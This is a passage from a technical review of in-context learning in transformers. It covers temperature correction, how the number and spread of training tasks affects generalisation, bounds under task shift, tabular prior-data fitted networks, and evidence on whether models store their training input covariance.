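| Layers | No correction | Best temperature | Error at that temperature |
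|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 65 | 3.3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 5,249 | 2.7 | 0.094 |
| 8 | 34 million | 2.4 | 0.036 |

The improvement with depth is slow because a temperature that suits the direction with too much variance is much too high for the other one.

The formula requires knowing the variances and noise level of the test data. Demir and Doğan therefore propose a rule that uses only the matching scores before the softmax. It sets the temperature proportional to the scores' second moment divided by their first moment. For a layer with G = I and inputs of variance a, the squared dot product of two different inputs averages a²d, and the dot product of an input with itself averages ad. Their ratio is a, the correct temperature for long prompts.

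In regression experiments with 50-dimensional inputs, the layer's error rose when the input covariance changed, and using the best temperature brought the error back to the level of the Bayes-optimal predictor's. Demir and Doğan set the layer's weights by a formula instead of training them, so the experiments test the temperature correction but not what a layer would learn.

They also increased the label noise on prompts with as many examples as dimensions. The gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor grew with the noise, and the best temperature closed it. This is an easy test, because the layer and ridge regression have similar errors when labels are very noisy. The formulas for large dimensions give both the layer at its best temperature and ridge regression a normalised error of 0.92 when the noise variance is ten times that of the signal. Without noise, the layer's error would be 0.5 even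 at its best temperature, and ridge regression's would be zero.

Demir and Doğan also tested Llama2-7B, a language model from 2023, on science questions, with some wrong but relevant answers among the examples in the prompt. A well-chosen temperature increased the share of exactly correct answers across various prompt lengths and error rates. The best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers, as the theory predicts for noise. The experiment changed the labels but not the input distribution, so it supports adjusting temperature to handle noisy examples but does not test whether a language model stores the covariance of its inputs.

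## Does training on more tasks, or more varied ones, remove the shortcut?

A transformer trained on enough distinct tasks stops relying on the particular tasks it has seen and solves new ones about as well as ridge regression. It still stores the input covariance, because each added task comes with inputs from the same distribution. Training on tasks whose weight vectors point in more directions helps with unfamiliar weight vectors, but it doesn't change what the model learns about its inputs.

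### Memorised tasks

Suppose that training uses only k distinct weight vectors, each in many prompts with fresh inputs and noise. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this training data treats the k tasks as the only possible ones. It estimates w as a weighted average of them:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|y - Xw_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A training task gets more weight when it fits the prompt better. If the training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, the noise variance is 1, and the prompt contains x = 1, y = 2.5, then the weights are 0.27 and 0.73 and the estimate of w is 2.46. On a new task with w = 5, the estimate approaches 3 as the prompt gets longer.

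This memorising predictor and ridge regression give different predictions on new tasks, so researchers can check which one a transformer resembles. But neither formula contains H, so a transformer that matches ridge regression on familiar inputs might still use a method that works only for the training covariance.

A single layer of linear attention can't memorise a list of tasks, because the best G depends on them only through their second-moment matrix A. In the theory of Lu and colleagues, such a layer handles new tasks as well as its training tasks once the number of training tasks, k, exceeds the dimension d. Deeper transformers can memorise individual tasks, and they stop doing so only when trained on far more of them.

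### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on pools of up to about a million tasks. Their main model had the GPT-2 architecture with 8 layers. They trained it on 128 million prompts of up to 16 input-label pairs, whatever the size of the pool. The inputs were 8-dimensional with H = I, the weight vectors came from N(0, I), and the label noise had variance 0.25.

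When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor, performing optimally on those tasks but much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions became less like the memorising predictor's and more like ridge regression's, on both training and new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per task without adding tasks. The extra prompts encouraged memorising only when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768). Above the threshold, they brought the model closer to ridge regression. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

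At the threshold, each task had appeared in roughly 4,000 to 8,000 prompts in the basic run, so the model had plenty of opportunity to memorise. The memorising predictor would also have had a lower training loss. Above the threshold, the transformer therefore generalises because it does not fit its training distribution as well as possible.

There were also too few training tasks for a memorised list of them to match ridge regression. For a new task, the nearest of 32,768 random weight vectors in 8 dimensions has a normalised error of about 0.1, while ridge regression with 15 examples has an error of about 0.03. To test whether the transformer might be storing the list imprecisely, which would blur the tasks together, Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the memorising predictor with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did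 better than this predictor.

Another test used weight vectors halfway between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the transformer did as badly on these vectors as the memorising predictor. With 1,024 it did better than that predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge.

Training also progressed differently above and below the threshold. In a smaller, 4-layer model, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. With task pools below it, the model's predictions on new tasks first approached those of ridge regression, then moved away as the model began to memorise. Stopping early would therefore have given a more general model. For most of these pools, the training time before the turning point grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. With pools above the threshold, there was no turning point, even when training ran for 2 million steps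 instead of 500,000. It is therefore unlikely that the model would have begun to memorise the larger pools with more training, although a finite experiment can't rule this out.

The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the dimension, from about 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the possibilities equally well grows exponentially with the dimension. Making the small model deeper or wider raised its threshold, as expected if capacity helps with memorising. Weight decay, which penalises large weights in training, lowered the threshold but also made the model less accurate.

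These numbers do not necessarily contradict Garg and colleagues, whose 20-dimensional model generalised well from only 10,000 weight vectors. The threshold marks the point where further training stops favouring memorisation, and models can already do well on new tasks below it. Garg and colleagues also used noiseless labels and a larger model, so their threshold may be different.

### What a larger pool leaves in place

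Liu and colleagues suggest that more diverse training tasks, for example from a larger pool, "may remove some" of the statistical shortcuts. They compared two transformers, one trained on 4,096 tasks and one on 65,536, where a task is a pair of a weight vector and a noise level. On familiar data, the model trained on more tasks was somewhat closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor, and its advantage was clearer when the noise level moved outside its training range. At the largest shift, the model trained on 4,096 tasks predicted about the same uncertainty as it would have on familiar data.

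Memorising the pool of training tasks would explain that last result. Training noise levels were typically near 1, and given their distribution, the noisiest of 4,096 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 1.6. A model that could only choose among those tasks would never predict the test levels of 2 or 4. The larger pool didn't cover those levels either, since the noisiest of 65,536 tasks would reach only about 1.8. The model trained on it must have learned, at least in part, to estimate the noise from the prompt. This supports the suggestion for one kind of shortcut, the use of memorised tasks.

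The experiment provides no evidence about the input covariance, which was the same for both pools and never changed.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why the number of tasks may not matter for some shortcuts. In training, they linked the noise level to the sign of the weights w, so that it lay between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.5 and 0.7 when all the coordinates were positive, and between 0.3 and 0.5 or between 0.7 and 0.9 when all were negative. At test, they swapped the two pairs of ranges and checked whether the predicted noise level fell in the correct pair.

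Accuracy on the familiar pairing peaked after about 20,000 training steps, when accuracy on the swapped pairing was 80%. With further training, accuracy on the familiar pairing stayed level while accuracy on the swapped pairing kept falling. Most of the wrong predictions were for the group that had been paired with that sign of w in training. The link between sign and group helps slightly on familiar data, because a noise level estimated from 99 examples is off by about 7%, so the sign of w is useful extra evidence near a boundary such as 0.5.

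Adding tasks would not discourage this shortcut, because the link between sign and noise holds for every task in the training distribution. The input covariance is similar, since it is the same in every training prompt. But a list of memorised tasks depends on which tasks were sampled, and it becomes less useful as the sample grows.

For one layer of linear attention, training on more tasks provably makes the layer store the covariance H more accurately. Zhang and colleagues prove that training on infinitely many tasks reaches the matrix G in the formula, which contains H. By the bounds of Wu and colleagues, a layer trained on more tasks gets closer to G.

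There is no such theorem for full transformers, but the evidence suggests the same conclusion. Garg and colleagues used a different weight vector for each of their 32 million training prompts, which is far more tasks than any threshold Raventós and colleagues measured. The model still did much worse than always predicting zero when the inputs were a third of their usual size. This failure may not come from a stored covariance, but training on more tasks had not removed it.

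### Tasks from a restricted region

A training pool can contain many tasks that are all alike. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated the number of tasks from their spread. They trained 10-layer GPT-2-type transformers on 10-dimensional problems with weight vectors of length 1. The training vectors all lay within an angle φ of a fixed direction, so they filled a cap on the unit sphere, which becomes the whole sphere at φ = 180°. Test tasks came from narrow bands at every angle from the fixed direction, and the prompts had about 50 examples.

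For φ below about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on the part of the sphere not used in training. With a label noise variance of 0.25, the change came at about 135°.

The restricted region can still cover most of the sphere. In 10 dimensions, a cap of 120° contains 94% of the sphere's surface, and a cap of 135° contains over 99%. In three dimensions, a 120° cap contains only 75%, yet Goddard and colleagues found the change at about the same angle. The angle therefore seems to matter more than the share of tasks covered. The change occurred at the same angle in models with 2 to 10 layers.

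The Bayes-optimal predictor for a cap could at best use the training task nearest to the new one. When φ was 45° or more, the transformers did better than this on tasks opposite the cap. As in the experiments with task pools, they generalised because they did not learn the optimal predictor for their training data. For the models trained on narrow caps, their assumption about w did help them beat least squares on familiar tasks when the prompt had few examples.

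A single layer of linear attention can't learn the shortcut that makes full transformers fail on reversed tasks. Its prediction is linear in the labels, so reversing w flips the sign of both the correct answer and the prediction. A layer trained on any cap therefore has exactly the same error on the opposite cap.

Goddard and colleagues varied both kinds of diversity by training 480 models on pools of 4 to 2,048 tasks from caps of different sizes. Models trained on few tasks did well only on those tasks. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap also solved new tasks from that cap. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap solved tasks from the whole sphere.

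Kwon and colleagues prove that a single layer trained on tasks from one subspace discards whatever part of a new task lies outside it. They also prove that if the training tasks come from several subspaces, the layer can solve any combination of those tasks, provided that prompts are long enough. The formula for G shows why. Suppose half the training tasks lie along one of two axes and half along the other, with equal variance. Then A is a multiple of the identity, as it would be if the tasks had pointed in every direction, so the layer handles w = (1, 1) even though no training task had two non-zero coordinates.

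Kwon and colleagues report similar behavior in GPT-2 models. This seems to conflict with the cap experiments, because even a 15° cap contains tasks with a component in every direction. The explanation may be that tasks from a subspace point both ways along each direction, while all tasks in a narrow cap point roughly the same way. Unlike a single linear layer, a full transformer can learn that w never points the other way.

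Goddard and colleagues also ran one experiment in which the inputs came from a cap and the weight vectors from the whole sphere. The models again began to generalise at a certain angle, here about 105°, but the results were much noisier. It is their only experiment that bears on what a model learns about its inputs, and it varied the inputs' directions rather than the number or spread of tasks. All the inputs had length 1, so the experiment provides no evidence about changes of scale.

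### Rare, extreme tasks

Tasks can also vary more in size. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian with the same variance. In a theoretical analysis, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) find that heavy tails in the task distribution make an unusual task easier to identify from its examples, but make learning from a limited training set harder.

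A small calculation shows the benefit of training on heavy-tailed tasks. Suppose each task is a single weight w with variance 1, the noise variance is also 1, and the prompt contains one example, x = 1, y = 5. If the training tasks were Gaussian, the Bayes-optimal estimate of w is 2.5, which attributes half the label to noise because a weight of 5 is so unlikely. If they came from a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance, the estimate is about 4.0. The tails of this distribution decay polynomially, so a large weight is more plausible and the estimate attributes less of the label to noise.

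The drawback of heavy-tailed task distributions is that a few extreme tasks can dominate the training loss. Azizian and Hasan measure how heavy the tails are by the number q of finite moments, where the q-th moment is the average of ‖w‖^q. They bound the difference between a model's loss on new data and its training loss. For a fixed prompt length, the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tasks, but it takes this simple form only if the allowed probability that the bound fails is at least the number of tasks times e^{−q}. With 10,000 tasks and a failure probability of 1%, q must be at least 14. A Student's t-distribution has that many finite moments only if it has more than 14 degrees of freedom, which makes it look much like a Gaussian.

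Azizian and Hasan's theory covers general models, and they tested its predictions on problems such as forecasting random processes. For one layer of linear attention, though, heavy-tailed tasks should not help. With unlimited data, the best G depends only on the tasks' second moments, so Gaussian and heavy-tailed tasks with the same covariance lead to the same matrix. With limited data, the extreme tasks make G less accurate.

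### When training tasks should differ from test tasks

Letey and colleagues derive a measure of how well the training tasks match the test tasks, for a single layer of linear attention with H = I in both training and test. With unlimited training data, it reduces to a short sum. Let aᵢ be the variance of the training tasks along direction i and bᵢ that of the test tasks, and suppose both sets of tasks vary along the same axes. The part of the error that depends on the match is then

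$$\sum_i b_i\left(\frac{s}{a_i+s}\right)^2, \qquad s = \frac{\sum_j a_j + \sigma^2}{N}$$

The fraction in brackets is the share of w in direction i that the layer loses to shrinkage, so the sum is large when test tasks vary most in the directions where training tasks varied least.

In the earlier example with evenly falling variances, the normalised error was 0.24 for test tasks along the strongest training direction and 1.14 for tasks along the weakest. The sum above accounts for 0.04 of the first error and 0.94 of the second. The remaining 0.20 in each case comes from random fluctuations in the prompt.

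The full measure also depends on how many prompts and distinct tasks the training data contain. It implies that adding training tasks can, surprisingly, increase the error on test tasks that match them badly. This happens in the weakest direction in the example. With very few training tasks, G is close to zero in most directions, so the layer predicts roughly zero and its normalised error is about 1. With more tasks, G grows in the other directions and picks up their random fluctuations but still does almost nothing for the weak one, so the error rises to 1.14.

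Letey and colleagues also find that training on the test distribution is not always best. Another distribution can do better only when training data is limited or when something else, such as the noise or prompt length, differs between training and test. Otherwise, training on the test distribution minimizes the test error itself.

The formula by Lu and colleagues for limited training prompts gives a simple example. Take H = I, prompts twice as long as the dimension and test tasks with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Train one layer on tasks like these and another on tasks with ten times the variance but the same noise. The normalised errors on the test tasks are:

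| Training prompts | Trained on the test distribution | Trained on tasks with 10 times the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2d² | 2.0 | 1.13 |
| 11d² | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 101d² | 0.515 | 0.548 |

The larger tasks have less label noise relative to their signal, so the layer learns the entries of G more precisely from the same number of prompts. G is then slightly too large for the noisier test tasks, but the gain in precision outweighs this error until training prompts are plentiful.

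The alignment measure also predicted the errors of nonlinear transformers that Letey and colleagues trained on linear regression. But it compares only distributions of weight vectors, so it can't show whether some choice of training tasks would protect a model against a new input covariance.

### Guarantees under task shift

Some recent theorems guarantee low error on shifted tasks for models much closer to real transformers than a single linear layer. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study regression with nonlinear functions whose values lie between −R and R. They bound the error on test tasks, apart from label noise, by

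$$4R\sqrt{(\chi^2+1)\,\Delta} \;+\; 2B$$

Here Δ is the gap in average error between the transformer and the Bayes-optimal predictor on the training distribution. B is the Bayes-optimal predictor's error on the test tasks. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures the shift between training and test tasks, and is large if tasks that were rare in training are common at test time.

The shift affects only the first term, apart from any effect on B. If the transformer comes close enough to the Bayes-optimal predictor in training, Δ is tiny and the first term stays small for any fixed amount of shift. Ma and colleagues show that a large enough transformer with enough training data can get that close. They also prove that B shrinks at the best possible rate as prompts get longer, and that this rate is faster for smoother functions, which are easier to learn.

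The bound can be loose. If the test tasks are drawn at random from a region that contained 1% of the training tasks, χ² + 1 is 100 and the first term is ten times as large as it would be without a shift. With R = 1 and a gap of only 0.0001, the first term rises from 0.04 to 0.4.

More importantly, χ² is infinite if some test tasks had no chance of occurring in training, so the theorem gives no guarantee for tasks outside a training cap or outside the subspaces that training covered. It also gives no guarantee when the input distribution changes. Ma and colleagues assume that all tasks share one input distribution when they prove that transformers can learn the Bayes-optimal predictor. In their framework, a task with a different input covariance therefore had no chance of occurring in training, and the bound is infinite. A transformer could meet every condition of the theorem and still store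 the training covariance.

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a different measure of distance. Its bound on the error has an extra term that depends on the Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions of tasks. This distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, and it stays finite even if the two have no tasks in common. The paper defines a task as a joint distribution of inputs and labels, so a new input covariance is one kind of task shift. The theorem requires bounded inputs and labels, which excludes the Gaussian inputs of the regression testbed. The bound also allows a larger error the further the test inputs move from the training inputs, so it too is compatible with a model that has stored the training covariance.

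## Is there evidence of such shortcuts in models people use?

No published study appears to have tested whether a model in everyday use stores the covariance of its training inputs. Tabular models are the closest practical counterparts of the regression testbed. Their training data clearly shapes their predictions, but most tests on shifted data measure only a loss of accuracy, which could have many causes. The evidence for language models is even less direct.

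### Tabular models and their synthetic training data

A tabular model fills in a missing column of a table, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Its prompt contains rows with known labels, and it predicts the labels of other rows without updating its weights. TabPFN and TabICL, two widely used families, are prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers trained mainly on synthetic tables.

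*The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) describes the training. A program draws a random rule for generating data, uses it to produce a table and hides some of the labels, which the network must predict from the other rows. Training on many such tables pushes the network towards the Bayes-optimal predictor for the program's output. Garg and colleagues trained their transformer in the same way, but this program's rules are far more varied than their w·x. Many are randomly generated structural causal models, in which each variable depends on some of the others.

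The program therefore acts as a prior. In *Shaping the Prior* (2026), Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues changed only the program, keeping the architecture, optimizer and computing budget fixed. They report higher accuracy on real tables when the synthetic ones included outliers, missing values and differences between labelled and query rows. This is good evidence that the training distribution matters, but it doesn't show what the weights store. A mismatched prior can also bias estimates of causal effects, according to *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026).

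### What standardising removes

Some mismatches are easy to remove. For example, standardising a column (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) cancels any change of units. The program by Bouadi and colleagues includes this among its transformations. It computes the mean and standard deviation from the labelled rows only, so that no information about the query rows leaks into the prompt.

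Standardising columns doesn't change the correlations between them. If a single layer of linear attention is trained on long prompts with uncorrelated columns, then tested on two standardised columns with correlation r, its normalised error is r², or 0.81 when r = 0.9. With 20 columns and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the error is about 47.

Tabular models are state of the art on standard benchmarks, as Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. Real tables often have correlated columns, so these models can't be applying one fixed matrix suited to uncorrelated inputs. Their synthetic training tables contain many patterns of correlation, so a deep model can predict better by computing the correction for correlation from the prompt.

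Standardising also does not remove any difference between labelled and query rows. If a column has mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in the labelled rows, a query value of 90 becomes 4, far outside the usual range.

### Tests on shifted tables

Researchers who test tabular models under "covariate shift" usually study query shift, in which they change the query rows but not the labelled rows. This is a poor test for a stored covariance, because a stored covariance would distort the model's estimate from the labelled rows and cause errors on familiar queries too.

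How well TabPFN does on shifted data, relative to other methods, depends on the comparison. The paper *TabPFN* (2025) compares the model with methods designed for covariate shift, some of which give more weight to labelled rows that resemble the queries. On simulated data with a single input, TabPFN had the lowest error in every setting. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) finds the model less accurate than XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on nine real datasets. The gap was smaller under covariate shift than when the relation between inputs and labels changed.

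*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on loan repayment, lead levels in children's blood and voter turnout. ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on the shifted rows. It fell most when the labelled and query rows came from households at different poverty levels.

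The simplest effect of a stored covariance wouldn't change ROC-AUC even if the labelled rows had also shifted, because multiplying every score by four leaves the ranking unchanged. Loza and colleagues' conclusion that training on real tables doesn't make a model more robust rests on an unreliable comparison. They count the TabPFN models as trained on real data, whereas Sharma and colleagues describe them as trained only on synthetic tables.

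*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies how to detect harmful shifts and uses a similar design on 14 datasets. For example, it separates familiar from unfamiliar rows by hospital or by whether a patient's admission was planned.

### From synthetic tables to real ones

The counterpart of covariate shift in the theory is the move from synthetic training tables to real ones. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, divide a model's error after this move into three sources:

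- the limited number of labelled rows
- the gap between the model and the Bayes-optimal predictor for its synthetic training data
- the mismatch between synthetic and real tables

Hülskamp and colleagues trained a TabICL-type model on tables with realistic synthetic inputs and labels from a small random neural network. They then compared its predictions with the Bayes-optimal ones, which they closely approximated with a long simulation. The model nearly matched the optimal predictions, with larger gaps at prompt lengths that were rare in training. But this test used only data like the training data, and they say that measuring the error caused by a mismatch between training and test data remains an open problem.

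Hülskamp and colleagues also compared models trained separately on the same kind of data. The models' predictions differed more on real datasets unlike the synthetic tables, so disagreement could serve as a warning. But if every model had stored the same covariance, they would make the same mistakes and agree, so disagreement would not reveal it. Hülskamp and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for any error the models share.

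Mismatches between synthetic and real tables seem to be common. In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) described each table by 21 properties, such as skew, missing values and the dependence between columns, and checked which real tables lay close to any of 1,024 synthetic ones. When the synthetic tables came from the program used to train TabICLv2, 57.9% of the classification datasets in TabArena, a standard benchmark, had a close match.

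Zhao and colleagues found that models with better coverage tended to predict better, but mainly because TabICLv2 ranked first in both coverage and prediction. The association largely disappeared once they removed each model's average coverage. Their results therefore don't show that a model does worse on the particular tables its training data failed to cover.

### When inputs carry information about labels

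In the regression testbed, the inputs alone contain no information about w, so an optimal predictor does not need H. In the synthetic tables used to train most tabular models, the inputs do carry information about the rule for the labels. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that even simple structural causal models link the distribution of the inputs to that rule. The Bayes-optimal predictor for these training data therefore uses the query's inputs as evidence about which rule applies.

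Suppose there are only two possible tasks. In one, every row has a 20% chance of belonging to class 1, and in the other an 80% chance. The labelled rows fit both tasks equally well, so a predictor that ignores where the query lies gives class 1 a probability of 0.5. If the query's inputs are three times as likely under the second task, the optimal probability is

$$\frac{1\cdot 0.2 + 3\cdot 0.8}{1+3} = 0.65$$

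Kobialka and colleagues trained TabICL on a small set of tasks with such a link, where they could compute both probabilities exactly. With two labelled rows per prompt, the model used the query's inputs almost exactly as the optimal predictor would. A second model, trained on data in which the query's inputs held no such evidence, did not use them. Only the training differed, so training must have stored the link between inputs and labels in the first model's weights. This is the clearest evidence that a tabular architecture stores a specific statistic, but Kobialka and colleagues trained these models for the experiment, and the optimal predictor needs this statistic too.

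Such a link can cause lasting errors if the real task never occurs in training. Suppose the training data contain only two tasks, both with label noise of variance 16. One has input variance 1 and weight 1, and the other has input variance 4 and weight 3. The real data have input variance 4 and weight 1. On average, each example's input raises the log-odds of the second task by 0.81, while its label lowers them by only 0.50. As examples accumulate, the Bayesian predictor becomes certain that the weight is 3, so its predictions are three times the correct size.

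The effect of a wrong prior normally fades as a prompt gets longer, but here it can't, because the correct combination of variances and weights had zero probability in training. Kobialka and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large. If training had paired the same variances and weights independently, the predictor would have converged to the correct weight. The proof is the closest formal parallel to the stored matrix G, but it concerns the predictor that training is meant to produce and doesn't show how often released models fail this way on real tables.

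### Looking inside tabular models

Sharma and colleagues looked for a quantity that tabular models compute from the prompt. They gave seven models prompts whose labels followed sine waves and tried to read the waves' frequency from the models' internal vectors. In TabPFN 2.5, a linear formula applied to these vectors accounted for 99% of the variation in frequency. A small model trained only on decision-tree tables reached 95%, up from 9% before training.

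Sharma and colleagues then copied parts of these vectors from one prompt to another to see whether the predictions would change accordingly. In a version of the small model built for regression, copying the 16 of 192 directions most closely linked to frequency produced 68% of the full effect, while copying 16 random directions produced only 6%. The model therefore uses information about the frequency that it extracts from the prompt. But the frequency describes how labels vary with the inputs, not how the inputs are spread. The same method could test whether a model computes the input covariance from the prompt, but they did not try this.

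Sharma and colleagues also review work by Biloš and colleagues, who found that some tabular models predict by a kind of vote, in which labelled rows that resemble the query count for more. A single layer of linear attention works similarly, measuring the resemblance between row i and the query as x_qᵀGxᵢ. A tabular model could therefore store a covariance in its measure of resemblance. Sharma and colleagues note that the study does not establish what this measure is or how the prompt affects it.

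### Pattern-matching in language models

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, asked whether language models learn in context by recalling their training text or by running a general algorithm. They mainly studied Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public snapshots from throughout training. Four of their six tasks used random tokens (words or parts of words), so the models could not have memorised the prompts:

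- copying the end of a random sequence when its beginning appears again
- doing the same when unrelated tokens interrupt the sequence
- picking the word at a fixed position in a list
- labelling a list according to which word it contains

The remaining tasks were translating single words and answering questions about countries that had swapped capitals.

Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters copied random sequences with 93% to 100% accuracy, which memorisation can't explain. But their accuracy depended heavily on the details of the task, as the results for the largest model show:

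| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a ten-token sequence | No interruption: 99.9% | Ten unrelated tokens: 70.7% |
| Picking a word from a list of four | Last word: 90.1% | Second word: 22.4% |
| Labelling by content | No distracting words: 99.4% | Ten distracting words: 66.9% |

The models also copied common tokens more accurately than rare ones. Niu and colleagues used a token's number in the model's vocabulary as a rough measure of how common it was, since common tokens tend to have lower numbers and counting every token in the training text was impractical. For the largest model, the correlation between this number and accuracy was −0.76. The gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training and then levelled off, so further training seems unlikely to remove it. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation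 nor a symbolic algorithm that works on any input.

The effect of frequency shows that the training distribution influences in-context learning, but it does not show that the models store token frequencies and use them as a shortcut. Training adjusts the vector for a rare token less often, and a poorly trained vector would also make copying harder. GPT-2's untrained positional encodings may cause errors on long prompts in a similar way. Frequency may not be the only factor, because common whole words gave higher accuracy than tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary.

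### Numerical regression by language models

Language models can also do regression when the examples in a prompt are numbers written as text. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on random functions of one to four inputs. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, with settings for how smooth the functions are and how quickly they vary. With up to 49 examples, the models' errors were generally close to those of regression with the correct Gaussian process, and well below those from copying the nearest example's label.

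Akata and colleagues then tested which Gaussian process made the models' predictions most probable. For functions of one input, a process that produces very rough functions did so. This result is weaker than it looks, because rough processes allow a wide range of predictions. Even predictions from a process that assumed smooth functions seemed to fit the rough process better. After a correction for this problem, the language models' predictions still best fitted functions that vary over short distances.

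Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions made its predictions fit those functions better. Training on correct answers tended to worsen the fit for rough functions, while reinforcement learning, which scored the model's own answers, improved the fit for both kinds. These changes show that training can store assumptions about the task in the weights. But an optimal predictor also needs such assumptions, so they don't amount to a stored input covariance.

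All these tests used inputs from 0 to 29 and a noise variance of 0.001, so they can't show what happens when the input scale or noise level changes. Demir and Doğan changed the labels rather than the inputs in their test of Llama2-7B.

Naim and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on a transformer trained specifically for regression, using nonlinear functions of ten inputs. Its normalised error was 0.23 on familiar data and rose to 0.77 when they widened the range of the inputs by a factor of 3. The labels had to be ten times as large to cause a similar rise. The model was therefore more sensitive to changes in the inputs than in the labels, as was the linear-regression model of Garg and colleagues. Both experiments measured a loss of accuracy, but they didn't identify what the model stores.

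### Why the theory does not carry over directly

A language model reads numbers as tokens, so doubling a number does not simply double a coordinate in the model's input. Multiplying 3.7 by 10 moves the decimal point, while multiplying it by 3 changes the digits to 11.1. Nothing in the text corresponds directly to H, although one could examine the covariance of the model's internal vectors.

The training data also differ because text, unlike the testbed's prompts, contains quantities in many units and ranges, and no single matrix would suit them all. A language model might still store a typical range of numbers, but results from training on one covariance give no reason to expect it to have stored that covariance.

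Softmax attention, many layers and normalisation already make small transformers behave differently from a single linear layer. In a language model, the parts that do regression must also handle grammar, facts and everything else in the training text, so even a correct theory of a small regression model may not describe those parts.

Outsiders also often don't know what data a model was trained on. To identify a stored statistic, they need to know its value in the training data and show that the model's errors depend on it. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model failed because a prompt was unfamiliar or because it was difficult. Tabular models are easier to study, because Zhao and colleagues could reproduce the programs that generated the training tables for both versions of TabICL. One could train two copies of such a model on tables with different input covariances but the same rules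 for the labels, then test each copy on both kinds of table. If each copy did well only on the kind it was trained on, even with longer prompts, that would be direct evidence of a stored covariance.
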